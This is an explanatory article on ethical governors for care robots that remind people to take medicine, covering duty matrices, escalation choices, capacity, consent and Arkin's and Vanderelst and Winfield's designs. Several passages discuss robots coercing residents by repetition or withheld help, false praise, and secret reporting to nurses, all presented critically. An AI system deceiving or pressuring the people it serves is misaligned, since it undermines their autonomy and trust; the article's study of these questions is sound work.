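# Ethical governors for assistive care robots and medication reminders

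## What an ethical governor in a care robot is

An ethical governor is a software component that evaluates a robot's possible actions against ethical rules and then blocks, ranks or starts them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin used the term in 2008 for a component meant to restrain armed military robots. Researchers have since applied it to care robots, which help older or disabled people, or their carers, with daily living, and much of this research concerns medicine. Most medication reminder products appear to have no governor and instead follow reminder times and escalation settings chosen in advance. Escalation means passing a problem from the robot to a human, such as a nurse or relative. Explicit governors remain mainly research prototypes and simulations.

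Suppose a robot reminds a resident that her blood-pressure tablet is due. She snoozes the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot's sensors show no sign that she took the tablet. Ramanayake and Nallur simulated this case in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) and gave the robot three options.

When the resident misses a dose, the robot can log it and reset its timer. This leaves the matter with her, but she goes without the dose. In the simulated home, an off-site care worker reads the records several times a week, so they may not learn of the missed dose for days. The robot can also remind her again, which gives her another chance to take the tablet and leaves her free to decline. But if it only repeats the reminder and she never takes the tablet, the result is the same as with logging, because she misses the dose and nobody is alerted. Or the robot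 can alert the care worker immediately. This gets her help fastest, but she no longer decides who knows.

Ramanayake and Nallur give these effects numerical scores. On their autonomy scale, obeying an instruction from the resident scores 1 and physically restraining her scores −1. Logging the missed dose scores 0.5. A further reminder scores −0.1 times the number of follow-ups so far. Alerting the care worker scores −0.7, the same as disobeying her outright. The wellbeing score depends on how many doses she has already missed in a row and on the medicine's impact, which they grade as low for a painkiller, medium for blood-pressure medicine and high for insulin. When their formula predicts that logging will reduce wellbeing, it gives alerting an equal gain.

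Ramanayake and Nallur chose these values for a deliberately simplified simulation rather than measuring them. The 0.5 for logging also rests on the assumption that the resident meant to skip the dose. If she forgot, or pressed "acknowledge" to stop the noise, the robot is not respecting a decision of hers by logging the missed dose. The blood-pressure tablet is a useful example partly because one missed dose is rarely an emergency, so the robot has time to find out whether she meant to skip it, but a run of missed doses does matter.

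### Where the dilemma comes from

The medication dilemma is the choice between accepting a missed dose, reminding the patient again and telling someone else. It is older than care robots. Ramanayake and Nallur trace it through the work of computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson to the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote about when one person may make medical decisions for another. In the original version, a competent adult refuses a treatment that a clinician recommended, and the clinician must decide whether to accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

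The Andersons first built this question into software that advised human health workers, and later into machines that act on their own. In Scientific American, they described a robot that uses an ethical principle to determine how often to remind a patient about a medication. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) reported running their approach in a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

Replacing the clinician with a robot changed the problem in two ways. A clinician can ask the patient why she refused and judge the answer, whereas the robot in the running example has only a button press and a sensor reading. The robot can also report the patient to somebody else, an option the clinician's version leaves out, and much of the ethical difficulty comes from that option.

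### Dispensers, companions and mobile robots

A medication dispenser releases pre-sorted doses at set times and records whether anyone collected them. It makes very few decisions itself. If it messages a resident's daughter an hour after a dose goes uncollected, it is following a rule that somebody chose during setup. Its records also can't confirm that the resident took a dose, since a person can collect a tablet and leave it on the table.

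Tabletop companions such as ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, also hold conversations. ElliQ looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it and uses large language models to talk with people who live alone. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) report in *Building a companion* that it can keep track of a user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user is unwell. A caregiver can suggest goals, but ElliQ promotes them only after the user agrees. If the user connects the device to health professionals, those professionals set the medication instructions.

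A mobile robot can go and find the person. Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with a telescoping gripper, went on sale in May 2026 for nearly $30,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* describes one that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting with Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old man with dementia, and his wife. The robot uses its own cameras and sensors, and others around the home, to work out who is in which room. It follows a programmed care protocol, posted on the couple's wall, that includes meal and medicine reminders. Some steps depend on events. For example, the prompts to wash start only after Marquis enters the bathroom.

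Of these products, ElliQ is the most likely to have a governor, because its maker has written so much about ethics. The company has a code of six principles, a guidance document on what the robot would never say or do, and safety controls on its behaviour. Yet Berlinger and colleagues describe no separate component that tests each proposed action against explicit rules. Two of the seven co-authors work for the manufacturer, one as its chief executive, so they would probably have known of such a component. However, their paper covers the company's ethical guidance and is not a technical specification, so it could omit such a component. Another maker could also run a governor without publishing the fact. The evidence supports the view that governors exist mainly in prototypes, but it cannot rule out one in a product sold in 2025 or 2026.

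The philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents helps to classify ElliQ. An implicit agent behaves acceptably because its designers built it that way, while an explicit one represents ethical principles in its software and uses them to compute what to do. A reminder timer with sensible settings is at most an implicit agent, which may be enough for many households. If a nurse and a resident have agreed on a phone call after two missed tablets, a counter can trigger it.

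The case for an ethical governor gets stronger as the robot takes on more tasks and the person's situation becomes less stable. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* argues that robots which schedule medication reminders and run safety checks for people with mild cognitive impairment will need ethical guidance functions. This impairment is a decline beyond that of normal ageing and affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. All these devices are meant to raise adherence, the share of prescribed doses a person takes as prescribed. Whether they do so is a separate question from how they should act when a reminder fails.

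### The parts of a governor

Every governor needs perceptions, a list of possible actions, some rules or values, a procedure for deciding, and a log. The Andersons' robot is an example. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) lists ten perceptions for it, including "medication reminder time", "refused medication", "ignored warning" and "low battery". The robot has six possible actions: charge its battery, remind, engage with the patient, warn, notify someone, or look for a task. Its values are seven duties, such as keeping commitments, preventing harm and respecting autonomy.

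From the current perceptions the software builds a matrix that gives each action a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. In the worked example of Anderson and colleagues, three duties score zero for every action. These are the other four:

| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Good to patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
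| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot chooses an action using a principle that compares these numbers and ranks the most preferable action first. Here it selects "remind", the only action that keeps a commitment, even though looking for a task would have scored better on the patient's good. Notifying someone violates autonomy twice as badly as warning the patient does, which matches the intuition that telling a nurse is a bigger step than speaking sternly to the resident. When the robot's perceptions change, as when the patient refuses the tablet, the scores can change and the principle can select a different action.

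*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), the paper on their tool for developing such principles, states the assumption behind the matrix, which is that, ethically, an action consists solely of the degrees to which it involves the relevant features. This makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but it also means that anything without a column has no effect on the outcome. For instance, the matrix has no column for privacy, although an alert to a relative discloses something about the resident's health.

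Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, raised a similar objection to the Andersons' earlier work, which relied on the three principles of autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. She argued that these were too coarse for elder care, which requires separating physical health from mental wellbeing and also considering dignity, bodily integrity and data privacy. Adding columns answers part of the objection, but somebody still has to think of each column beforehand and find sensors that can fill it.

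The governor's log records its reasoning and is separate from the robot's option of logging a missed dose. In Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation, the governor stores the identifier of every rule that an action would break and the recorded expert opinions that influenced the result. It can produce a short written explanation from both. A care worker who wants to know why the robot stayed silent on a given day can then look for the step that went wrong.

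### Obligations, prohibitions and duties that can give way

A rule in a governor is usually either an obligation, which is something the robot must do, or a prohibition, which is something it must not do. Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated robot has one of each. It must not disobey the user's instructions, and it must report to the care worker if the resident acknowledged the reminder but did not take the medicine.

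If the obligation is applied strictly, the robot in the running example must alert the care worker every time the resident misses a tablet, including the first. But if the resident says, "Leave it, and don't call anyone," the robot must either break the prohibition by reporting her or break the obligation by keeping quiet. If both rules are absolute, neither option is permitted.

A common remedy is to treat such rules as prima facie duties, an idea from the philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. The robot then has a duty to respect the resident's wishes and a duty to protect her health, and the facts determine which takes priority. Her wishes might outweigh the risk to her health if she refuses one blood-pressure tablet, but might not if she refuses insulin. The approach depends on the weights given to each duty, and Ross's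 theory doesn't specify them, so designers need another source for them.

### Top-down, learned and hybrid methods

In a top-down method, designers write the principles or rules into the software before anyone uses it. This makes the robot's behaviour predictable and lets people inspect its reasons. Misselhorn raises two difficulties. The first is that neither philosophers nor the public agree on which moral principles are correct. The second is that almost any new fact can matter morally, so no finite set of general rules can cover every case. A rule-writer would have to foresee, for example, a resident whose doctor stopped the tablets that morning. Misselhorn does not think this second problem is fatal, since rules that cover only some cases can still be useful. Writing them is laborious, though. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that adapting a rule-governed autonomous vehicle to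 one locality would take nearly 200 rules.

A learned method, called "bottom-up" in the literature, starts from examples or feedback. A robot might learn from records of what experienced carers did after missed doses. It can pick up local habits that no designer would think to write down, including bad ones. Ramanayake and Nallur point out that nobody can guarantee that what such a system learned is ethical, because nothing in it defines ethical behaviour. Misselhorn adds that no single component can be identified as the source of its moral decisions. She would confine purely learned systems to the laboratory.

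Hybrid methods fix a framework of values or rules and let learning adjust how the robot applies it. Misselhorn's own proposal, which nobody had built when she published it, starts from interviews with older people about which values matter to them in care. Each new user would then choose between options in a series of imagined situations. The robot would use these choices to build a profile of how that person ranks values such as autonomy and health, and would keep adjusting it as the user commented on its decisions. The robot in the running example could then roughly estimate, before the first missed tablet, whether this resident would want anyone told. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot is also a hybrid, but it learns from a care practitioner's recorded opinions, and its balance between wellbeing and autonomy is a setting that a care facility can change.

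Misselhorn classes the Andersons' system as top-down, while Ramanayake and Nallur list *GenEth* among the hybrids. Both classifications are defensible, because the software derives its principle from cases that ethicists have judged, and the robot then applies that principle as a fixed rule. For the person living with the robot, it is more useful to know who can change the weights after installation, and whether she can. In the Andersons' design, the ethicists set the weights, which is Misselhorn's main objection.

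Language models have made learned behaviour much more common in robots that people can buy. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, describe a shift from pre-scripted roles toward "quasi-autonomous companionship and assistance". Research on governors has moved toward hybrids that can supervise learned components. For example, *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes combining a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a check against explicit symbolic rules. The proposed system is for robots that handle objects, and the paper gives the lack of a unified real-time system of this kind as its motivation.

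## What the robot should do when a person refuses medicine

Before writing a rule about missed doses, people have to decide how often the robot may remind the resident, whom it may tell, and what happens when she says no. A programmer can't answer these questions alone, because the prescriber knows how much a missed dose matters, and the resident knows what she is willing to put up with and whom she trusts.

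### Why people miss doses

In the running example, the resident acknowledges the reminder to take her blood-pressure tablet but does not take it. The robot records the same two events whatever her reason, but the right response depends on that reason.

A person who has not taken her tablet may have forgotten it, perhaps because the phone rang. Another reminder then helps her do what she already wanted to do, but its timing matters. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, compare a robot that announces each dose at the scheduled time with one that speaks only if the dose is still untaken. They suggest that the second might better support her independence because it gives her a chance to remember unaided. It has to monitor her to do this, though, and if its sensors miss her swallowing the tablet, the reminder could lead her to take another.

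A person who refuses medicine may be avoiding a side effect. Blood-pressure medicines can make people dizzy when they stand up, and someone who fears a fall may see the tablet as more dangerous than high blood pressure. Repeating the reminder won't stop the dizziness. The person needs to speak to somebody who can change the dose or the drug, so the robot should offer to contact their nurse or pharmacist.

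If a person refuses tablets because her doctor has stopped them and nobody has updated the robot, she is right to refuse. Each further reminder then encourages her to take them by mistake, and an alert about a missed dose would mislead whoever received it. The robot should stop prompting for that medicine until someone has checked the prescription.

Or she may have thought about it and decided against the tablet. At 88 she might accept a higher risk of a stroke in exchange for feeling well this year. Her doctor may disagree and try to change her mind, but the choice is hers if she understands it. In that case, the robot should record her refusal and stop.

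Asking "Did you mean to skip this one?" would often reveal that a resident had forgotten her medicine. It would work less well for the other reasons, because people answer indirectly. In *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, London, Razin and colleagues describe an invented patient, Ann, whose doctor has urged her for several visits to see a dietitian. When sweets come up again, Ann says, "what do I have to lose?" Her doctor understands that she is agreeing to see the dietitian. Software that summarised only the literal words would miss this, because nobody mentioned a dietitian on that visit. Similarly, a resident who tells the robot "the doctor and I have been through all that" might mean that the prescription has changed, that she has refused the tablet, or that she wants the robot to be quiet, so a person who knows her history should find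 out which.

### Decision-making capacity

Whether a refusal settles the matter depends on whether the person has the capacity to make that particular decision. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats adults as having capacity unless someone establishes that they lack it, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that. The assessor considers whether an impairment of the mind or brain leaves the person unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a choice.

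The test of mental capacity applies to one decision at one time. A woman who can no longer manage her savings may still be able to decide whether to take a painkiller, yet not understand what would happen if she stopped taking insulin. Capacity can also fluctuate, since an infection or a new medicine can leave someone who was clear in the morning confused by evening. A capacity assessment recorded when the robot arrives would therefore be a poor guide to any later refusal.

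A reminder robot can't assess whether a person has the capacity to refuse medicine. An assessor talks with the person, explains the choice in simpler words if necessary, and may come back at a better time of day. A button press doesn't show what the person understands. A refusal shows little more, although people may be tempted to question the capacity of those who refuse and not of those who agree. The robot can, however, detect a change that deserves a human's attention, such as when a resident who has managed her own insulin for twenty years suddenly starts declining it.

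Refusal is hardest to handle when the person has mild cognitive impairment. She may have capacity for most decisions about her medicines and still forget whether she took this morning's tablet. When she says no, she may be refusing the treatment, or she may wrongly believe that she has already had it. London and colleagues add that setting up an assistant is difficult because the user has to foresee her needs, plan around what the device can do, and then instruct it, which takes the same faculties whose decline the assistant is meant to offset. Relatives can help, but some people have none, and others find the help intrusive. This situation is close to typical for medicine reminders, because people often get one when their memory is failing.

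### The ACCOMPANY framework

The most developed answer to the question of who should prevail comes from ACCOMPANY, a project that the European Union funded from 2011 to 2014. Its engineers adapted Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, as a home companion for older people living alone. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, gave the project a framework of six values:

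- autonomy, being able to set goals in life and choose the means to them;
- independence, being able to carry out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources;
- enablement, having the means to realise one's goals and choices;
- safety, being able to avoid pain or harm readily;
- privacy, being able to pursue one's goals unobserved;
- social connectedness, having regular contact with loved ones and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet.

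When these values conflict, autonomy should normally take priority. Sorell and Draper argue for this by comparing older people with younger ones. A middle-aged man who depends on his daughter for meals and laundry can still see friends she disapproves of. Younger people who become forgetful or unsteady after an accident also keep the right to run their own lives, so older people with the same problems should keep it too. Serious cognitive impairment might remove that right, but not everyone develops it in old age.

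Sorell and Draper rank autonomy above safety because not every threat to safety ends in major injury. A person who would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair should be free to get up, and a robot that intervened at every such risk would leave her little autonomy. They also put social connectedness below autonomy because contact can "empower busybodies", so the user should choose her own contacts. If a healthy older user misses her tablets, they say a sensor should alert her rather than a remote carer, and she can then take them or not. In the running example, the robot would remind the resident and tell nobody else.

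One proposed exception to respecting competent decisions is a user who orders a lifting robot to drop him from a high balcony. The robot should refuse even if he has decided competently, because it would not normally be able to tell that he had. But a robot can't tell whether a refusal of insulin is competent either. If uncertainty alone justified overriding people, the robot could override almost every refusal, and competent residents would lose a right that other adults have. It is better to consider how much harm would follow if the robot accepted a refusal that the person was not competent to make. For one painkiller the harm is usually small, whereas for insulin it could be fatal.

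Sorell and Draper also discuss an objection on behalf of carers. Their framework accounts for the threat carers can pose to an older person's autonomy, but not for the carers' own work and sacrifice. On this objection, perhaps a person should have less freedom to take risks, and the robot should report more to her carers, as she comes to depend on them more. Sorell and Draper are not persuaded, at least for ACCOMPANY's intended users, who have moderate physical disabilities and nearly complete cognitive function. They generally put the burden of proof on the carer who wants to know more or to veto a decision.

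That reply is convincing for a skipped painkiller. It is weaker for months of untreated high blood pressure, if a stroke would leave the patient's daughter caring for her for years. Draper and Sorell (2014) give such outcomes more weight in their end-of-project report, *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*. They write that there is much to be said against incapacitating harm even when a person freely risks it, because it makes her more dependent and may narrow her later choices.

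*Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) criticises care-robot design in general for treating autonomy as all or nothing, so that either the person is competent and decides alone or a proxy decides for her. This leaves out people who can make some decisions but not others, and competent people who prefer to decide with their families. Li cites research on patients who chose to spend their last weeks in hospital mainly to spare their relatives, whatever they themselves preferred.

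Judging capacity one decision at a time deals with the first problem. The second is a fair criticism of a robot that only reminds the resident and then falls silent. She might want to talk to her daughter before she stops taking a tablet, and the robot could offer to place the call. But the wish to decide together is still hers, so Li's argument supports offering the call, not sending an alert without asking the resident.

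### What older people and carers said

Draper and Sorell wanted to know whether the people affected would rank the values in the same way. With project partners they held 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Some groups consisted of older people, others of informal carers such as relatives, and others of paid carers. As Draper and Sorell describe, each group discussed invented cases in which an older person and somebody else disagreed about a robot:

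- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers. Her robot reminds her to take antibiotics and to walk about. She ignores the prompts to walk and tells her nurse that she is moving more.
- Frank, 89, talks about fishing with one old friend. His daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online forum.
- Nina, 70, has become rude since a stroke. Her robot withholds help until she says please.
- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and gambles online. His daughters-in-law want the robot to block the poker site and alert them to every fall.

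Participants mostly looked for an agreement before asking whose wishes should prevail. Older people talked of compromise, informal carers of persuasion and paid carers of negotiation. If that failed, the older groups tended to let the older person decide, and informal carers expected to give in eventually. Paid carers also accepted that they could not force anyone, but they were less willing to give way. One said that letting the robot report falls was "the bare minimum" if Louis wanted support to stay at home.

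Participants broadly agreed that autonomy should come first, except where there was a risk of serious harm. In every group, most felt that the robot should summon help after a fall even if Louis had told it not to. Most supported a compromise that would give him time to get up first and let him choose whom the robot called, but not let him switch the alert off. Participants therefore disagreed with a strict reading of the framework on this point, and Draper and Sorell concluded that safety might matter more than they had thought.

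The study offers only indirect evidence about refusing medicine, because none of the four people refuses a tablet. Marie is grateful for the antibiotic reminders, and participants found medicine reminders much less controversial than a robot that tried to stop someone smoking or drinking. Draper and Sorell themselves extend the reasoning about falls to medicines, arguing that a robot could alert someone when missed doses reach a dangerous level. In their project report, they add that the user should not be able to override this final threshold. In their paper from earlier in 2014, they had kept the missed-tablet alert with the user.

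The extension is reasonable for insulin but harder to defend for a blood-pressure tablet. A woman who has declined a tablet can still take it an hour later, whereas a man lying on the floor may be unable to help himself. The researchers also wrote the scenarios to bring out conflicts between their own six values, and acknowledge that this almost certainly biased the results. They did not count opinions or claim that the findings would generalise.

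### When a reminder becomes pressure

Draper and Sorell define persuasion as getting someone to change their attitude willingly, and coercion as forcing someone to do or accept something against their wishes. By these definitions, a robot that repeats itself until a resident gives in has coerced her, even if it never touches her, because it has worn her down without changing her mind. Participants saw that it could be useful for a robot to keep trying when human carers would tire, but they wanted a time limit on any pressure it applied.

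Whether the robot should remind a resident again depends on what the next reminder would add, rather than on a set number. If she has forgotten, it gives her information she lacks. If she snoozed the alarm, she asked for another. Once she has said no, repeating the message adds nothing new and only makes refusing more tiresome. A nurse could come back with a new reason, such as a recent blood-pressure reading. In 2014, Draper and Sorell thought that robots could only simulate such a discussion and so had little or no scope for real persuasion. That judgment looks dated now that companions that use language models can respond to a worry about dizziness. But a robot that argues well can also wear someone down, so a limit on reminders should cover arguments too.

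The robot should not withhold its other services to get a person to take medicine. Participants worried that Marie would become dehydrated if the robot refused to fetch drinks so that she would walk to the kitchen. A robot that held back a glass of water until the resident took her tablet would be using her dependence against her. Draper and Sorell also warn against coaxing such as "let's do it together", which can treat an adult's objection as childish stubbornness. Such coaxing would be especially insincere with medicine, because the robot doesn't take any.

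Guilt is a subtler form of pressure. ACCOMPANY's designers worked on an "empathic mask", a simple face on a tablet screen that could show worry, pleasure or displeasure. Sorell and Draper thought it might help isolated people keep up their social skills. Using it to get someone to take medicine is harder to justify. A sad face after a refusal gives the person no reason to think the medicine is good for them. If it works, it is because they don't want to upset the robot, even though it has no feelings.

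False encouragement has a kinder motive, as when a pill-sorting robot praises a poor attempt so that the person keeps trying. But a person may act on what she hears about her medicines. "You're doing really well with your tablets" could reassure someone who has missed four of them. Some participants were relaxed about small deceptions. One suggested showing Frank the fishing forum and pretending to have pressed the wrong button. Draper and Sorell point out that moral philosophers usually think intentional deception undermines autonomy, even when it leads someone to try something he might enjoy. A robot can encourage people honestly by praising what they have actually done.

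Secret reporting is deceptive as well. Sylvester, Temesgen and colleagues, in *Autonomy and Dignity for Elderly Using Socially Assistive Technologies*, define robot deception as intentionally misleading the user or others involved in her care, which can include concealing facts or capabilities. A robot that secretly reports a resident's missed doses to a nurse conceals a capability from her. The definition also covers misleading others on her behalf, so if the resident asks the robot to tell her daughter that she took the tablet when she did not, it should decline.

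Some of the paid carers liked the idea of a record that patients could not falsify. One said, "They cannot cheat, right?" An older participant found it "very Big Brother-ish". Draper and Sorell side with the patient, arguing that other adults can exaggerate to their doctors about how well they follow advice, and that no one should lose that freedom by accepting a robot. They prefer another paid carer's suggestion that the nurse and patient look at the record together, with the patient's consent.

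This still allows an alert that the resident opposes, as long as it is not secret. She should know from the start which events trigger an alert, and the robot should tell her when it sends one. The best argument for secrecy is that she might otherwise unplug the robot. But she is entitled to unplug it if she has capacity, and if she may lack capacity, a person should assess her.

### Agreeing in advance

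Many of these disputes are easier to resolve if the resident has decided beforehand whom the robot may tell, about which medicines, and when. Several participants assumed such an agreement already existed. "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house," said one older Dutch participant, who thought the user should therefore accept what it does.

Draper and Sorell develop the idea into a procedure. Somebody should meet the person individually, explain what the robot can do, ask which functions she would find useful, and tell her how to refuse or withdraw. She should normally be able to veto sharing data with particular groups or individuals. Draper and Sorell also suggest a trial period with the robot, and perhaps one without it, so that she knows what she would be giving up. She might also be able to pause the monitoring briefly, although an abusive carer could pressure her to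 do this to hide poor care.

The resident might agree to two more reminders for her blood-pressure tablet if she doesn't respond, and none if she clearly refuses. The robot would tell her nurse after three missed days in a row and would never tell her son. The agreement should also record what to do if the nurse doesn't answer.

Under such an agreement, she can authorise the robot to tell a nurse about missed doses, but she can't sign away her right to refuse the next one. Draper and Sorell accept that nobody should compel a person to cooperate, but they think the body that supplied the robot can reasonably take it back if she persistently ignores its purpose. They say this falls short of coercion if the goals were reasonable and she understood them from the start. That is questionable if the alternative to the robot is a care home, which is how one informal carer described the choice. Removing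 the robot because she refused a tablet would also end the reminders for medicines she does want.

Mild cognitive impairment causes the most trouble when a person changes her mind. Suppose a resident agreed in March that the robot could tell her daughter about missed insulin, and in October she says, "Don't tell her." If she has capacity for that decision, her new instruction should replace the old one. If she has lost it, the March agreement may be the best evidence of what she wanted. The robot can't tell which is true, so the agreement should specify what it does if she later objects. The robot could stop alerts about low-risk medicines as soon as she asks, and for insulin pass her request to a nurse she has already chosen. A human who reviews the agreement with her regularly would also notice changes in her wishes or capacity before a missed dose makes the decision urgent.

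### An escalation table for three medicines

The table below applies these arguments to a resident who lives alone and has agreed to the steps with her prescriber. **It is an illustration, not clinical advice.** The numbers are invented, and a clinician would have to set the real ones for each patient and medicine.

| Medicine | She doesn't respond | She says no | The robot can't tell whether she took it | Whom it tells |
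|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, taken for mild pain | Remind once more, then log | Accept and log; offer to contact the nurse if she is in pain | Stop prompting and log the uncertainty | Nobody, unless she asks |
| Blood-pressure tablet, once a day | Remind twice more within the agreed hours, then log | Ask once for the reason, log it, and offer a call to the pharmacist | Ask her; if it is still unclear, stop prompting | The nurse, after three missed or uncertain days in a row |
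| Insulin | Remind once more after a few minutes, then call | Tell her that it is calling the nurse, then call | Don't prompt her to inject; call for someone to check | The nurse on call at once, then a second contact if nobody answers |

The robot calls the nurse soonest when a resident refuses insulin, because going without it can become an emergency within a day for some people, and an accidental second dose can lower blood sugar to a life-threatening level. The resident may still have good reason to refuse. If she isn't eating, for example, she may be right to hold back a mealtime dose, and the nurse can work that out with her.

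## Whether the governor blocks, ranks or starts actions

Some entries in the table above require the robot not to act, such as by telling nobody about a missed painkiller, while others require it to act, such as by calling the nurse about insulin. A governor that can only block actions can stop the robot from reporting the painkiller, but it can't make the robot call about the insulin if the rest of the software never proposes the call. Designers therefore have to decide what powers to give a governor as well as which rules.

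### Arkin's governor for armed robots

Arkin named his governor after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the governor as a "bolt-on" component between the robot's control software and its actuators, the parts that carry out an action. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor either allows or blocks the command.

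The governor first turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as one that the target is near a medical facility. It then tests these against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a military's instructions on when its forces may fight. For example, one prohibition applies if the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the governor stops the attack. Otherwise, it checks whether the rules of engagement oblige the robot to attack, and stops the attack if they don't. Finally, it looks for a weapon and a firing position that would limit harm to bystanders, and stops the attack if the harm would still be out of proportion to the military need.

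Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the governor grants or denies permission through a "permission-to-fire variable". In effect, this stays false unless the proposed attack passes every test. The governor checks the obligation only after the control software has proposed an attack, so even the obligation is just another condition for firing and never makes the robot fire.

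When the governor stops an attack, the robot does nothing or takes an acceptable alternative, and the governor notifies the operator and the planning software. Arkin defends this caution in a chapter for the United Nations' disarmament office, UNODA (2017), arguing that a robot can hold fire when a target is uncertain because, unlike a soldier, it doesn't need to protect itself. Holding fire can still lead to deaths if soldiers depend on the robot, but killing a civilian is irreversible.

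### Why doing nothing is not a safe default in care

If the same kind of governor controlled a care robot's alerts, the robot could tell the nurse about missed doses only if no prohibition applied and the resident had missed the agreed number. This would protect the resident from needless reports. But if a sensor failed, the governor would have no evidence of a missed dose, so it would not permit an alert and nobody would be told. An unreported missed dose could be dangerous if the drug is insulin, though it may not matter for a painkiller.

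The governor could also fail the patient even when the sensors work perfectly. If the control software responds to each missed dose by resetting the reminder timer, it never proposes an alert. Resetting the timer breaks no prohibition, so the governor does not intervene.

If the default were reversed, the robot would alert the nurse unless a rule forbade it. It would then report the resident whenever it lost sight of her, and the nurse might start to ignore the alerts. The default has to depend on the medicine, as it does in the table above.

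Arkin and his colleagues expected their design to suit homes and healthcare too, but thought it would need a richer logic there. They had used a simple one for weapons because the laws of war are fairly clear about what they require and forbid. For healthcare they suggested deontic logic, a logic for reasoning explicitly about obligations, permissions and prohibitions.

When Arkin's laboratory moved into care, it built a governor whose rules start actions instead of stopping them. Arkin told Weng that rules had replaced the original constraints, and that guides for occupational therapists had replaced the law of war. The new governor, which he built with Jaeeun Shim, watches a Parkinson's patient and their carer and has a small robot step in when the relationship goes badly. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that it does nothing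 unless ethical considerations prompt it to intervene.

### Predicting what the person will do

A governor that can start actions needs some way to choose among them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, proposed an "ethical layer" that simulates the result of each possible action before the robot acts. They tested it with two small humanoid robots in an arena measuring 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot had the ethical layer and the other stood in for a human. Two tables marked the places they could walk to, and the researchers could designate either as dangerous. About once a second, the layer went through four steps:

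1. **Generate candidate actions.** The layer guessed which table the "human" was heading for from the direction of its head, and assumed that it would walk there in a straight line. The ethical robot could go to either table or to one of three points along that line, where it would be in the way.
2. **Simulate each one.** The layer projected both robots along their paths at their estimated speeds. If they would come within half a metre of each other, it assumed that both would stop.
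3. **Score the outcomes.** Each robot got a safety score, q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is its final distance from the danger in metres. This gives about 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If the human had given no order and its score was above 0.75, the layer added the two scores together. Otherwise, it counted only the human's.
4. **Pass the result to the controller.** If the best and worst candidates differed by more than 0.2, the layer replaced the robot's destination with the best one. If not, the controller carried on with its own plan.

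The scoring follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's survival. Vanderelst and Winfield chose these laws for a demonstration and doubted that they would suit practical use.

The robot behaved as intended in all four main experiments. Left to itself, it turned away from a dangerous table it had been heading for. When the human ordered it to go there, it went. When the human walked towards danger, the robot stepped into their path, although this brought it closer to the danger than the human was. In the last experiment, the robot had orders to go elsewhere, but it stopped the human before obeying.

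These results show that the layer can override a controller in time to prevent harm, but the experiment made the human very easy to predict. The human had two possible destinations, always walked straight, and moved at no more than 3 centimetres a second, while the ethical robot could reach 8. Overhead cameras tracked both.

When Vanderelst and Winfield added a second human and sent the two towards different dangers, their ethical layer behaved in a way they had not foreseen. The robot went to the slower human, who was further from danger, because the layer picked the single action with the highest total score and didn't plan a second rescue. The sensible plan would have been to stop whoever was closest to danger and then try to reach the other. They proposed formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to look for unwanted behaviour. They argued that a separate layer makes this easier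 because engineers can examine it apart from the rest of the robot.

### Applying the simulation to a missed dose

Vanderelst and Winfield discussed a patient who refuses a medicine, though they didn't test their layer on medicines. They suggested the robot should keep reminding her as long as the expected benefit of the medicine, or the harm of going without it, stays above a threshold. A health worker or a database could supply the figures.

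Those figures would show what the tablet does for her, but not how she would respond to another reminder. Suppose the layer compares giving one more reminder with only logging the missed dose. It scores each option by the chance that she then takes the tablet, and subtracts 0.2 from the reminder's score because it would disturb her. The numbers in this example are invented.

On the assumption that she forgot, the layer might put the chance that she takes her medication at 70% with a reminder and 10% without. The reminder scores 0.5 and logging scores 0.1, so the robot reminds her. On the assumption that she has refused, the chances might be 5% with a reminder and zero without. Logging then scores higher, at 0 compared with −0.15 for the reminder. But the gap is smaller than the 0.2 that Vanderelst and Winfield's layer needs to intervene, so a controller that already planned to remind her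 would still do so.

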